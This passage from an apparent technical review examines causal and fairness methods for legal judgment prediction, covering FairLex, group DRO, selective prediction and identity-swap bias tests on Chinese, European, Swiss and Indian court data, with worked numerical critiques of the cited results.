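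To test whether the causal arrows mattered, the researchers replaced them with arrows between strongly correlated factors. Predictions were 4.5 points more accurate on average with the causal graphs. This is better evidence than comparing against no graph, but the correlation graphs only included pairs with a correlation above 0.5, and may have done worse because they had fewer arrows.

Some evidence suggests that the penalised network also used better clues. For robbery, seizure and kidnapping, the ordinary network focused on words such as "bag" and "value", while the penalised one focused on "grab" and "rob". Human raters scored the usefulness of the ordinary network's keywords at 3.18 out of 5 and the penalised network's at 3.74. They rated the penalised network's keywords higher for all five groups of charges, though sometimes by as little as 0.05 points. On the injury and murder cases,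 the gaps between men's and women's error rates shrank by a quarter to a third. But men make up roughly 90% of defendants in such cases, and the paper gives no margin of error for these gaps.

### Asking a language model about the arrows

In *LLM-Assisted Causal Structure Disambiguation and Factor Extraction for Legal Judgment Prediction*, Liang, Ma and Zhu (2026) kept most of this design but used a large language model to filter the keywords and settle the undecided arrows. They gave the model relevant law and case material and asked which of two factors causes the other, if either does. They mostly followed its answer but left some probability for the alternatives.

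They compared the method with BERT, CASAM and AC-NLG, the system for loan disputes, on three Chinese datasets.

| Accuracy (%) | Similar charges | Legal questions | Legal events |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 88.45 | 78.64 | 72.37 |
| CASAM | 86.19 | 81.37 | 71.08 |
| AC-NLG | 88.48 | 83.85 | 74.11 |
| Graph with language model | 89.31 | 85.72 | 74.26 |

CASAM did worse than BERT on two of the three datasets, so its gains on English texts do not reliably carry over to Chinese. The new method beat BERT by 0.9 points on similar charges. Its accuracy fell to 87.3% without the language model's keyword filter and to 87.9% without the legal material in the prompts, both below BERT's accuracy. This suggests that much of the gain comes from the language model's legal knowledge.

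Liang and colleagues also replaced the arrows chosen by the language model with the same number of random ones. The chosen arrows gave higher accuracy for all five groups of charges and with every amount of training data. The number of arrows therefore can't explain the improvement, a possibility that Liu and colleagues' comparison could not rule out. But this result only shows that the choices were useful for prediction. A language model could improve accuracy by linking facts to the charges they usually accompany, even if it got some causal directions wrong.

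### Estimating why courts reverse judgments

In *FAIR*, He, Gu and colleagues (2023) studied why Chinese appeal courts reverse judgments on whether someone past retirement age is legally an employee. Legal experts helped draw the causal graph, which includes the facts, the legal basis for the judgment, the ruling and unobserved confounders such as the judge's personal views.

Because they cannot measure those views, they use an instrumental variable, a factor that affects the outcome only through the cause of interest and is unrelated to the confounders. Their instrument Z is the facts of the case, the cause T is the legal basis, and the outcome Y is the ruling. The estimated effect is

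ΔY / ΔT,

where ΔY is the difference in the average ruling between cases with facts a and cases with facts b, and ΔT is the difference in how often courts use the legal basis in those two sets of cases.

Suppose that in cases with facts a, courts rely on a law article 80% of the time and rule for the worker 60% of the time. In cases with facts b, the figures are 50% and 45%. Use of the article differs by 30 points and rulings for the worker differ by 15, so the estimated effect of the article on the ruling is 15/30, or 0.5.

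The facts of a case are unlikely to be a valid instrument, because they can affect the ruling in many ways besides the choice of article. To address this problem, He and colleagues train a text encoder to predict which of four articles apply and use its output as the instrument instead. This makes the instrument relevant to the articles but does not remove its other links with the ruling. For example, whether a worker already draws a pension might help predict both the articles and the ruling.

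The estimates enter the neural network through the training labels. Ordinary label smoothing replaces a certain label, such as 1, with a slightly less certain one, such as 0.95, to keep the model from becoming overconfident. He and colleagues vary the amount for each case:

pᵢ = (1 − εᵢ) yᵢ + εᵢ / K, with εᵢ = 0.1 × the sum of the estimated effects in case i.

Here yᵢ is the original label and K is the number of possible outcomes. With two outcomes and a summed effect of 0.5, a label of 1 becomes 0.975. The network learns how confident to be about each training case, but it gets no direct information about which facts matter or which way the arrows point.

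The training set has 5,785 cases. The test set has 416 appeal cases, including 98 reversals.

| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawformer (pretrained on Chinese legal texts) | 63.9 | 68.8 | 56.1 | 58.1 |
| Longformer | 58.7 | 59.6 | 54.7 | 59.6 |
| BERT | 60.1 | 71.6 | 58.3 | 59.3 |
| Bi-LSTM | 61.5 | 63.9 | 23.1 | 35.9 |

All four models improved, but only Lawformer and BERT reached the accuracy of always predicting the negative outcome, and none of the models had reached it before. That baseline is 64.9%, because the published precision and recall imply that 146 of the 416 test cases had the positive outcome.

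BERT's accuracy rose by 11.5 points, but its F1 rose by only one. By the same calculation, it predicted the positive outcome 252 times before the change and 144 times after it. It made fewer false positive predictions but missed more actual positives, so much of the accuracy gain may come from predicting the positive outcome less often. He and colleagues do not report accuracy on the 98 reversals separately. They mention ordinary label smoothing as a control but give no separate scores for it, so how much the causal estimates contributed is unclear.

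### Whether a test could reveal a wrong arrow

The three studies that estimate causal effects also check their estimates in similar ways. In the placebo test, the researchers replace a factor with random values, and its estimated effect should fall to about zero. They also estimate the effect again on part of the data, where it should stay roughly the same. Liu and Liang and their colleagues also add a random confounder, which should leave the estimates unchanged. The estimates passed these tests.

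A spurious signal, such as the paragraph numbers in the older Strasbourg dataset, could also pass these tests. Random numbers put in their place would show no link with the outcome, adding a random variable would not affect the link between paragraph numbers and outcome, and half of the cases would show that link about as well as all of them. The tests can detect an unstable estimate, but not a missing confounder or a causal arrow that points the wrong way.

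Comparing several algorithms on the same data is a harder test of causal discovery. Wasmatkar, Adhikary and colleagues (2026), in *Can Causal Discovery Algorithms Help in Generating Legal Arguments?*, had legal experts label 150 Indian homicide cases with 17 concepts, then ran six causal discovery algorithms on the labels. Each algorithm produced a different graph, and only six arrows appeared in more than one graph. Three of those six point to "political rivalry", a concept present in two cases.

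Even when several algorithms link the same two factors, the direction of the arrow may not make sense. Half of them drew an arrow between physical assault and property disputes, which Wasmatkar and colleagues read as running from the assault to the dispute. All five killings over property involved an assault, but the dispute would normally come first. For political rivalry, the researchers call the causes "predictive", as distinct from the true social and political causes. Such arrows may help a lawyer guess what else a case involves, but they do not show what would happen if one fact were different.

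All these methods are limited because finished judgments are written with hindsight. Soh (2021), in *Causal Inference with Legal Texts*, notes that holding a judgment's text constant can therefore bias an estimate instead of removing confounding. Soh suggests using the briefs from both sides instead or, for appeals, the lower court's judgment.

He tried this with 7,046 petitions to the US Supreme Court, to see whether coming from a state court or a federal appeals court affects a petition's chance of being heard. The estimates varied with how he converted the briefs into numbers, balanced the two groups and calculated the effect. The final ruling can't influence documents written before it, but the researcher still has to decide which differences between cases could be confounders.

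## Training for equal performance across groups of litigants

Causal methods try to control which facts a model relies on, whereas *FairLex* (Chalkidis, Pasini and colleagues, 2022) measures whether models predict equally well for different groups, such as male and female applicants. It also tests five alternatives to ordinary training that might close the gaps in performance.

### Four courts and ten attributes

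| Cases | Task | Attributes |
|---|---|---|
| European Court of Human Rights, 11,000 | Which Convention articles the state violated | Respondent state, applicant's gender, applicant's age |
| US Supreme Court, 9,262 | Which of 14 issue areas the case belongs to | Type of respondent, direction of the decision (liberal or conservative) |
| Federal Supreme Court of Switzerland, 85,000 | Whether the court approves or dismisses the request | Language, region, legal area |
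| Chinese criminal courts (from CAIL2018), about 100,000 | Length of the prison term, in six bands | Defendant's gender, region |

The American task is to sort cases by subject, not to predict judgments. Some attributes, such as legal area, describe the case rather than a person whom a court could discriminate against. The respondent states fall into two groups: those in central and eastern Europe and those in the rest of the continent.

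Chalkidis and colleagues inferred the gender of Strasbourg applicants from words such as "he" and "Mrs", and their age from the year of birth. They could not determine the gender in 3,306 of the 9,000 training cases. They kept these cases in the training data but excluded cases of unknown gender when computing the group scores. For each court, they used a small hierarchical BERT model with extra pretraining on that court's texts, and tested it on cases later than its training cases.

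### Measuring the gaps

Chalkidis and colleagues call a model fair if it performs equally well for every group. They calculate macro-F1 separately for each group g, written mF1(g), and report three figures for the G groups:

- The average is (1/G) Σ mF1(g), so a small group counts as much as a large one.
- The group disparity is √[(1/G) Σ (mF1(g) − average)²], the standard deviation of the group scores.
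- The worst-group performance is the lowest mF1(g).

With ordinary training, the Strasbourg model averaged 53.2 out of 100 across the two groups of states. It scored 44.9 in the worse group, so it must have scored 61.5 in the better one, which was cases against central and eastern European states. Those states make up 80% of the training data. The disparity, which is half the difference between the two groups' scores, was 8.3.

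Disparity alone can be misleading. *HALF* reports the same Strasbourg test for eight language models released in 2024 and 2025. The disparity between the groups of states was only 2.5 for LLaMA-8B and 6.5 for GPT-4.1, but LLaMA-8B's average score was 24.8, while GPT-4.1 scored 53.8 on its worse group. Among the five stronger models, the disparity between states ranged from 5.6 to 10.6, while the disparity between men and women was at most 2.4. The gap between states is therefore not limited to small BERT models.

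### How the training methods differ

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all N training cases:

L = (1/N) Σ Lᵢ.

Suppose 80% of the cases belong to group 1, with an average loss of 0.4, and 20% to group 2, with an average loss of 0.9. The average loss over all cases is 0.50. Reducing group 1's average loss by 0.1 lowers the overall average four times as much as doing the same for group 2, so training favours the larger group.

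The simplest alternative is balanced sampling, which draws the same number of cases from each group at every training step. Both groups then count equally, so the loss in the example becomes 0.65. The other four methods also use balanced sampling. In the formulas below, L(g) is the average loss of group g, and λ sets the strength of a penalty.

- Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises Σ w(g) L(g), where the weights w(g) add up to 1. At each step, it multiplies every weight by e^L(g) and rescales them, so groups with higher losses gain weight. In the example, the weights go from 0.5 each to 0.38 and 0.62, and then to 0.27 and 0.73 if the losses stay the same.
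- Risk extrapolation (V-REx) minimises the average loss plus λ × Var(L(1), …, L(G)), a penalty for differences between the groups' losses. The variance in the example is 0.0625, so with λ at 0.5 the penalty adds only 0.03 to the loss of 0.65.
- Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) minimises (1/G) Σ [L(g) + λP(g)]. The penalty P(g) is large if adjusting the final classifier would suit group g better. This pushes the model towards features for which one classifier works best in every group.
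- Adversarial removal, which Santosh and colleagues used to hide the respondent state, minimises the average loss minus λ × L_adv, where L_adv is the error of a second classifier that guesses the group.

Adversarial removal can stop a model from encoding which group a case belongs to, but the model can still predict worse for that group because the method does not directly train for equal performance.

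### What happened to average and worst-group scores

Each cell gives the average macro-F1 across groups, then the worst group's. The scores are means over five training runs.

| Attribute | Ordinary | Balanced sampling | Adversarial removal | Group DRO | IRM | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strasbourg, state | 53.2 / 44.9 | 54.4 / 48.9 | 53.8 / 47.9 | 55.0 / 49.8 | 53.8 / 48.1 | 54.6 / 48.3 |
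| Strasbourg, gender | 57.5 / 54.4 | 57.8 / 54.5 | 54.6 / 51.5 | 56.3 / 55.0 | 53.8 / 52.5 | 54.6 / 53.2 |
| Strasbourg, age | 54.1 / 46.2 | 56.0 / 48.7 | 48.9 / 40.6 | 52.6 / 44.3 | 54.8 / 49.5 | 55.0 / 49.8 |
| US, respondent type | 75.1 / 70.8 | 75.2 / 70.9 | 56.9 / 53.1 | 74.5 / 71.6 | 73.4 / 68.2 | 73.8 / 68.2 |
| US, direction | 78.1 / 76.6 | 77.1 / 76.0 | 41.0 / 40.3 | 77.1 / 75.4 | 78.1 / 75.4 | 78.2 / 77.1 |
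| Swiss, language | 67.8 / 65.0 | 66.4 / 61.7 | 62.6 / 59.0 | 70.5 / 69.9 | 68.3 / 66.7 | 67.2 / 62.4 |
| Swiss, legal area | 69.4 / 56.9 | 67.1 / 55.5 | 65.6 / 50.0 | 57.5 / 52.6 | 67.8 / 55.8 | 66.6 / 56.0 |
| Swiss, region | 69.7 / 63.9 | 67.9 / 62.3 | 67.4 / 61.5 | 67.7 / 60.2 | 68.7 / 63.2 | 68.4 / 62.4 |
| China, gender | 60.2 / 60.1 | 59.4 / 59.1 | 53.3 / 52.1 | 59.2 / 57.9 | 56.4 / 55.7 | 58.5 / 58.3 |
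| China, region | 59.3 / 56.4 | 58.2 / 55.9 | 53.5 / 50.8 | 58.9 / 55.7 | 58.0 / 54.9 | 58.6 / 54.4 |
| Mean of all ten | 64.4 / 59.5 | 64.0 / 59.4 | 55.8 / 50.7 | 62.9 / 59.2 | 63.3 / 59.0 | 63.6 / 59.0 |

For the Strasbourg states, all five methods raised both scores, with no loss of accuracy. But for four attributes (Swiss legal area, Swiss region and both Chinese ones), no method improved on ordinary training for the worst group. Balanced sampling and group DRO helped the worst group for four of the ten attributes, IRM and V-REx for three, and adversarial removal for one. Some of these gains are tiny, such as the 0.1 points from balanced sampling for gender in Strasbourg.

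Averaged over the ten attributes, every method except adversarial removal lowered average macro-F1 by 0.5 to 1.5 points, and the worst group's score also fell slightly. The paper's text gives average losses of 0.17 points overall and 0.78 for the worst group, but these figures do not match its published scores.

Group DRO produced the clearest success across the three Swiss languages, where it raised the average score by 2.7 points and the worst-group score by 4.9. It failed across legal areas, where it reduced the disparity from 9.6 to 5.6 only by making predictions worse. The average fell by 11.9 points and the worst group's score by 4.3. Adversarial removal had a similar effect across US decisions grouped by direction, where it halved the disparity but lowered the average from 78.1 to 41.0.

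### Why no method worked consistently

Most of the methods assume that a model learns too little about some groups during training, often because those groups are small. But the smallest group had the lowest score for only four of the ten attributes. In Switzerland, public law has the most training cases of any legal area and the lowest score, 56.9, while penal law scores 83.4. Penal law may score higher because Swiss criminal judgments are more uniform and therefore easier to predict. If the facts section of a public-law case leaves out what decided it, giving the case more weight in training will not help.

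Groups also differ in their mix of outcomes. In the Strasbourg test data, 57% of the cases against western and other states had the outcome that the model predicted worst, compared with 7% of those against central and eastern European states. Chalkidis and colleagues note that these training methods worked in controlled experiments, whereas in the court data both groups and outcomes are unbalanced and their proportions change over time. However, the model did not generally do worse on groups whose mix of outcomes had changed more.

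Another problem is that reweighting the groups has little effect when a large neural network fits its training cases almost perfectly, because the loss is then near zero for every group. The model may still fail on new cases from one of them. Sagawa and Hashimoto (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that group DRO failed for this reason unless they limited how closely the model fit the training data, for example by stopping training early. With such limits, worst-group accuracy rose by 10 to 40 points on one language task and two image tasks.

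Chalkidis and colleagues stopped training early, but the example settings in their code repository, *Fairlex* (2022), use overall macro-F1 to evaluate the model, not its performance on the group it performs worst on. These settings also set every penalty weight to 0.5. Tuning these choices for each court might give better results.

Adversarial removal can also discard useful information, as with the respondent state in Strasbourg cases. The type of respondent in a US case is probably a clue to the issue area. Losing that clue could explain the 18-point drop in the average, although Chalkidis and colleagues do not test this explanation.

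Some gaps may also be too unstable to correct. The ordinary Strasbourg model in FairLex scored 60.6 for women and 54.4 for men. *Fairness Beyond Performance* (Santosh and Chowdhury, 2025) repeated the training with the same data and pretrained model, and that model scored 45.1 for women and 48.2 for men.

### Equal reliability

Santosh and Chowdhury were mainly concerned with whether a model's confidence is equally informative for each group. This matters in selective prediction, where a court or law firm uses only the model's confident predictions and leaves the other cases to people. The model's confidence is the highest probability it gives to any outcome. If this is above a threshold γ, the model outputs a prediction, and otherwise it abstains. Coverage is the share of cases in which it makes a prediction, and risk is the share of those predictions that are wrong.

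Their illustration has eight men and eight women, with six correct predictions in each group. Suppose the two errors about men are the model's least confident predictions, while the two errors about women are its most confident. If the model abstains on the two least confident cases in each group, it is right about all six remaining men but only four of the six remaining women. Accuracy goes from 75% for both groups to 100% for men and 67% for women.

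Santosh and Chowdhury measure this with a refinement score, which compares every correct prediction in a group with every wrong one:

Rf = (pairs in which the wrong prediction has higher confidence) / (c(n − c)),

where c of the n predictions are correct. In the illustration there are 12 pairs per group, and Rf is 0% for men and 100% for women. Random confidence would give 50%.

The table shows results for ordinary training on the FairLex data. Lower refinement scores are better.

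| Group | Macro-F1 | Refinement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Strasbourg, central and eastern European states | 50.3 | 10.3 |
| Strasbourg, other states | 43.8 | 27.6 |
| Swiss cases in French | 71.4 | 25.0 |
| Swiss cases in Italian | 64.1 | 18.5 |
| Chinese cases, men | 59.1 | 31.4 |
| Chinese cases, women | 59.6 | 30.0 |

In the Strasbourg cases against other states, the model was less accurate and its confidence scores were less useful for detecting its errors. In the Swiss cases, it was more accurate in French, but its confidence was more informative in Italian. A model that performs as well or better for one group may therefore still be less reliable for that group.

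The paper also reports the area under the risk-coverage curve, which is harder to interpret. If risk is a share of errors, the area cannot exceed 1, but the published values for the Chinese cases are 1,887 for men and 151 for women. The ratio is about 12 to 1, almost the same as the ratio of men to women in the training data, so the values seem to grow with the size of the group. Santosh and Chowdhury's conclusion that models are often overconfident about large groups relies on these values and is therefore doubtful.

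Both measures depend only on the order of the confidence scores, so neither tests calibration, which is whether predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. A model that gave 99% confidence to its correct predictions and 98% to its errors would get a perfect refinement score, but a lawyer who took the 98% literally would be badly misled.

Santosh and Chowdhury then tested the five FairLex alternatives and DeepCORAL, which penalises differences between groups in how the model's internal features vary together. They compared each of the six methods with ordinary training on ten attributes, making 60 comparisons. The gaps between groups in macro-F1 and in refinement each narrowed in about half of the comparisons, but average refinement got worse in about 50 of the 60. The area measure, which is comparable between methods because the groups stay the same size, improved in only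 five, all in the Strasbourg data. Three of those five used balanced sampling.

Extra pretraining on the court's own texts did more for most of the weaker groups. Compared with a general-purpose model, it raised macro-F1 in the Chinese data from 51.0 to 59.6 for women and from 53.6 to 59.1 for men. Refinement in Swiss public law improved, falling from 42.3% to 33.3%. Exceptions included Strasbourg applicants aged 35 or under, for whom refinement worsened. FairLex similarly found that BERT had a higher worst-group score than a simple word-counting model for all ten attributes.

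### Whether abstaining makes predictions fairer

Santosh and Chowdhury do not report each group's accuracy at a given coverage, so their results do not show how many cases a court would have to leave undecided to treat groups more equally. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) reports these accuracies for five datasets of photographs, X-rays and short texts, none of them legal. Abstaining raised average accuracy on all five but often widened the gaps between groups. When a model judging whether one sentence follows from another abstained on half the cases, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next-worst, widening the gap between them from 12 points to 20.

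On a dataset of celebrity photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell as the model abstained more. Jones and colleagues prove that this happens under fairly general conditions when a model is wrong about most of a group before it abstains. They give each correct prediction a positive score equal to its confidence, and each wrong one the corresponding negative score. If these scores form a bell curve centred below zero, abstaining removes the cases near zero, and confident errors make up a growing share of the rest. If the curve is centred above zero, accuracy rises instead.

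Models trained with group DRO largely avoided the problem because their accuracy was similar across groups before they abstained. This remedy may not work on court data, where group DRO often failed to equalise performance.

Abstention also changes who gets a prediction. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) examine this under UK law in *Unequal Uncertainty*, using credit decisions and reoffending predictions as examples. If a model is less certain about an under-represented group, members of that group will more often face slower decisions by a person without the model's help. The researchers argue that this could amount to unlawful discrimination under the Equality Act 2010, even though the confidence threshold is the same for everyone. They consider it legally safer to show every prediction and flag the uncertain ones, though this also carries risks, and it is uncertain whether it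 leads to better decisions.

Abstaining therefore buys higher average accuracy at the price of deciding fewer cases, but it does not reliably buy fairness.

### Equal performance is not equal treatment

A model can perform equally well for two groups and still treat them differently. In this made-up example, a model predicts verdicts for 100 men and 100 women:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 50 who should be convicted | 50 guilty, 0 not guilty | 30 guilty, 20 not guilty |
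| 50 who should be acquitted | 20 guilty, 30 not guilty | 0 guilty, 50 not guilty |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| False guilty rate | 40% | 0% |
| False not-guilty rate | 0% | 40% |

The disparity is zero by FairLex's measures, but all the errors about men are wrongful convictions and all the errors about women are wrongful acquittals. If the same facts are borderline for both groups, changing the defendant's gender would change the predicted verdict in 40% of the cases. An identity-swap test would detect this, but comparing macro-F1 would not.

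A model may also give the same answer whatever the defendant's gender but be less accurate for women, because their cases are more varied or the text leaves out more relevant information. Some attributes, such as the type of case, can't sensibly be swapped, because changing a few words doesn't turn a tax dispute into a robbery. *LLMs on Trial* (2025), which evaluates language models on Chinese criminal cases, measures bias and "imbalanced inaccuracy" separately. It defines bias as a systematic pattern linked to a characteristic such as gender, and imbalanced inaccuracy as a difference between groups in how closely predicted sentences match the real ones.

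Equal performance also depends on the recorded outcomes. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, where courts convicted members of group Y on weak evidence, the model that uses group matches 80% of the recorded outcomes for Y, and the model that ignores group matches 70%. Both match all the outcomes for X, so the model that uses group has the smaller accuracy gap and the higher worst-group accuracy. In this example, the model that ignores group has the higher macro-F1 for Y, 0.67 against 0.44, because the model that uses group never predicts an acquittal for Y.

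## Swapping gender and religion in legal text

Researchers can use identity swaps to train a model as well as to test it. In counterfactual data augmentation, a program uses a list of word pairs, such as "his" and "her", to turn "the applicant lost his job" into "the applicant lost her job", and leaves the recorded outcome unchanged. *FairLangProc* (2025), a software package for making language models fairer, offers a two-sided version, which keeps both the original and the altered copy, and a one-sided version, which keeps only the altered copy.

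Suppose 100 women and 100 men bring a claim, and 60 of the women and 40 of the men win. Two-sided augmentation adds a male copy of every woman's case and a female copy of every man's. Each gender then has 200 cases and 100 wins, so the swapped words no longer predict the outcome. If a program instead replaces every case with its copy, 60 men and 40 women win, and the model learns the opposite bias.

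### Crime words in legal BERT models

A model can pick up bias before it sees any court outcomes, because pretraining on ordinary or legal text teaches it which words tend to occur together. Bozdağ, Sevim and Koç (2024), in *Measuring and mitigating gender bias in legal contextualized language models*, studied the link between gender and crime in BERT-based models, using template sentences filled with crime words from an FBI database. The same group's earlier paper, *Gender bias in legal corpora and debiasing it*, studied older word embeddings, which represent a word the same way in every sentence.

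Template tests generally rely on BERT's ability to predict a hidden word, though Bozdağ and colleagues devised their own scoring method. Suppose a model gives "he" a probability of 60% and "she" 10% in the sentence "___ committed robbery". It may give "he" a higher probability in every sentence, so the tester also hides "robbery" and measures the probabilities again. If "he" now gets 50% and "she" 20%, the mention of robbery made "he" 1.2 times as likely and "she" half as likely. The natural logarithms of these ratios are 0.18 and −0.69, and the difference between them, 0.87, measures how strongly the model links robbery with men.

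To weaken such links, Bozdağ and colleagues fine-tuned legal models on text from the European Court of Human Rights. They then used LexGLUE, a suite of seven English legal language tasks, to confirm that debiasing had not harmed the models' general language understanding. Two of the seven tasks use cases from the same court. Extra training on the court's text could raise scores on those two tasks for reasons unrelated to gender, which might hide a small loss caused by debiasing.

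They also propose a penalty that lowers a model's performance score if the model is biased. A model with a score of 80 and a strong bias could then rank below a model with a score of 79 and a weak bias. How far below depends on the size of the penalty, and whoever sets it has to judge how much accuracy a given amount of bias should cancel out.

A lower template score doesn't guarantee fairer predictions. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) cites earlier findings that measures of bias inside a model often don't predict how fair the model is on a real task. The paper therefore measures the fairness of LegalBERT's predictions directly, using the 11,000 Strasbourg cases in LexGLUE.

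Their method adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

L = L_CE + λ × L_SCM,

where L_CE measures errors in predicting the Convention articles and λ sets the strength of the penalty. L_SCM acts on the model's representations of 38 pairs of opposites that describe warmth or competence. According to the stereotype content model, a theory from social psychology, these are the two dimensions on which people judge social groups. For comparison, El Kacemi and colleagues trained one model with the word pairs shuffled and another with conventional pairs of gender words. They trained each version five times.

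None of the penalties reduced the gaps between demographic groups in positive prediction rates or error rates. Classification performance did not change either. The failure of the gender pairs is the most relevant result here because such pairs are designed to address gender. But the main comparison used the value of λ that gave the best performance, which may favour weak penalties. About 80% of the cases were also too long for the model, which received only the first and last 256 tokens of each, so the experiment provides little evidence about gender clues in the middle of a judgment.

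The penalty did change the explanations. In all five training runs, the words that an explanation method ranked as most important became worse at reproducing the model's prediction on their own. The shuffled pairs had the same effect, so a change in what a model appears to rely on is poor evidence that its predictions have become fairer.

### Hindu and Muslim names in bail cases

In *Are Models Trained on Indian Legal Data Fair?*, Girhepuje, Goel and colleagues (2023) used swaps to test a model rather than to train it. They drew 10,000 cases at random from a corpus of more than 900,000 Hindi legal documents from Uttar Pradesh and trained a decision tree to predict whether the court granted bail, which it did in 36% of the cases.

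The tree receives two crime categories, such as theft or murder, and five keywords instead of the whole text. The researchers used an algorithm to sort the vocabulary of the cases into 85 topics, then took each case's keywords from the leading words of the two topics that fit it best. One case has the keywords "Mohammad", "cow slaughter", "animals", "recovered" and "bor". Because the keywords describe a topic, a name among them may not belong to the accused.

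Girhepuje and colleagues selected cases with a Hindu or Muslim name among the keywords. They replaced each name with one from the other community and measured how much the predicted probability that the court would deny bail changed.

| Crime | Gap in predicted probability of denial |
|---|---|
| Theft | 0.48 |
| Dowry | 0.38 |
| Murder | 0.071 |
| Drugs | 0.054 |
| Overall | 0.237 |

They call this a test of demographic parity, but it compares each case with a swapped copy of itself rather than comparing two groups of different people. This makes the result easier to interpret, because a gap of 0.48 for theft cannot come from Hindus and Muslims committing different kinds of theft.

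Girhepuje and colleagues also counted how often a new name reversed the prediction, because the gaps do not show which community the model favours. Across 11 murder cases where the model had predicted denial of bail, Hindu names switched the prediction to bail 69 times and Muslim names 53 times. Across three dowry cases where it had predicted bail, Hindu names switched it to denial 22 times and Muslim names 13 times. They conclude that the model favours Hindus in murder cases and is biased against them in dowry cases.

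Hindu names caused more reversals in both directions, but the researchers may simply have tried more Hindu names than Muslim ones. Some reversals also involved no change of religion, because the substitutes included names from the same community as the original. A decision tree can learn to associate a particular name with bail from a handful of cases, which would make its predictions erratic without consistently disadvantaging either group.

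Girhepuje and colleagues stress that their results do not show bias in the courts. Hindus are the majority in Uttar Pradesh, so a model has more of their cases to learn from. The study does not give the tree's accuracy or try to remove the bias, so it does not show how removing it would affect accuracy.

In *Judging by Appearances?*, Basu, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the influence of identity on bail predictions. They used the same corpus, but indicated identity with faces instead of names. They translated about 16,000 cases into English and paired each one with police photographs of Black and white men and women from Illinois. The pairing is artificial, but because the same facts appear with every group, any difference in predictions must come from the picture. Four models that process both images and text did poorly, and were highly confident in about 68% of the cases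 where they wrongly denied bail.

Basu and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the bail decisions while blocking all attention to the image, and supplied similar past cases at prediction time. They report substantial gains in accuracy and in two measures that focus on wrongful denials. Better accuracy alone cannot show that the models did not use the photograph they still received during testing, because training on thousands of bail decisions would probably raise accuracy with or without the block.

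### Swapping identities in questions about Indian statutes

*InSaAF* (Tripathi, Donakanti and colleagues, 2024), which shares several authors with the bail study, combined testing for bias with debiasing. Its task is simpler than predicting a judgment: a prompt gives a section of the Indian Penal Code, a person and an action, and asks whether the section applies. In one example, the law is section 300, on murder, and "Prabodh, a Marathi male" has planted a tree in a garden, so the right answer is "no".

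Each prompt combined one of 15 sections of law with one of about 100 actions, three quarters of them criminal, and one identity for the person. The identities covered 32 regional groups, seven castes, six religions and two genders, which gave about 74,000 prompts. The answer was "yes" for about 7% of them.

All prompts with the same law, action and type of identity form one sample. For religion, a sample has six prompts. The relative fairness score (RFS) is the share of samples in which the model gives the same answer to every prompt, right or wrong. Tripathi and colleagues combine it with F1 in a legal safety score:

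LSS = (1 + β²) × RFS × F1 / (RFS + β² × F1).

With β at 1, the value they use, this is the harmonic mean of fairness and F1. A higher β gives fairness more weight.

The results for LLaMA-2, a language model with seven billion parameters, show why the safety score includes F1 as well as fairness. Before fine-tuning, the model answered "no" to almost everything. This made it almost perfectly fair by the RFS, and it was usually right because about 95% of the correct answers in the test set were "no". But its F1 was close to zero, so its safety score was too. The older LLaMA model had a higher safety score because its F1 was higher.

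Tripathi and colleagues fine-tuned both models separately on two training sets. The larger set had 14,805 prompts with the identities included and swapped. The smaller had 446 prompts, with the identity deleted and the name replaced by "X". They trained for two passes through the larger set and 30 through the smaller one, then tested every model on 37,194 prompts with identities.

The paper presents its results as curves, not as a table of scores. The safety score rose for both models with both training sets, and the final models had high F1 and high fairness. Partway through training, however, LLaMA's F1 fell sharply while its fairness rose. Both then improved.

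Deleting identities worked about as well as swapping them and used a thirtieth as many prompts. Both methods may have worked because the model learned the task better. Each combination of law and action has one correct answer, regardless of who the person is, so a model that always answers correctly is also perfectly consistent across identities. Removing reliance on identity therefore does not reduce accuracy here, though it can when real judgments contain label bias or proxies. The test prompts follow the same template as the training prompts, so the gains may not carry over to full case files.

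### What a combined score can hide

A single safety score makes it easy to rank models, but it can rise while fairness falls, as in this invented example:

| | RFS | F1 | LSS, β = 1 | LSS, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

With equal weights, the model seems to have become safer, although it now treats identities differently in 20% of the samples instead of 5%. With β at 2, the same model seems to have become less safe. The penalty that Bozdağ and colleagues propose has the same weakness, so a combined score is useful only alongside its parts.

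The fairness score also depends on the number of identities. If a model gives a stray answer to 1% of prompts at random, regardless of identity, it will be consistent in about 98% of gender samples, which have two prompts each, but in only about 72% of region samples, which have 32. Comparing the two scores would wrongly suggest a strong regional bias.

### Accuracy after training on swapped text

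*LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems* (2025) reports accuracy and fairness separately, though not for legal text. Its baseline model was 7.2 percentage points more accurate for one gender than for the other. Adding a copy of each sentence with the pronouns swapped reduced the gap to 0.7 points but lowered overall accuracy to 95.6%. The paper attributes this drop to the large number of near-duplicate sentences.

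Using a language model to write more varied counterfactual examples gave the highest accuracy of the three models and a gap of 1.9 points. The paper presents this as an improvement in both respects, which is true only in comparison with the baseline. Simple swapping gave lower accuracy but a smaller gap.

### Traces that remain and swaps that change the case

A list of names and pronouns misses many signs of identity. In the example with the keyword "Mohammad", swapping in a Hindu name would still leave "cow slaughter", an accusation that hints at religion in a country where many Hindus hold cows sacred. Gender is also hard to remove from Strasbourg judgments. *HALF* used a language model, o4-mini, to infer the applicant's gender where the dataset did not record it. This cut the share of cases with unknown gender from 38.6% to 15.1%, and a check of 50 cases found no obvious systematic errors.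 A model trained to predict violations could pick up some of the same clues.

One alternative to swapping is to restrict the model's input. *IBPS* (2025), a bail prediction system built on 150,430 judgments from Indian High Courts, uses the relevant statutes and factual attributes such as age, health, criminal history and time in custody. This excludes stray names, but not the effect of policing on a criminal record.

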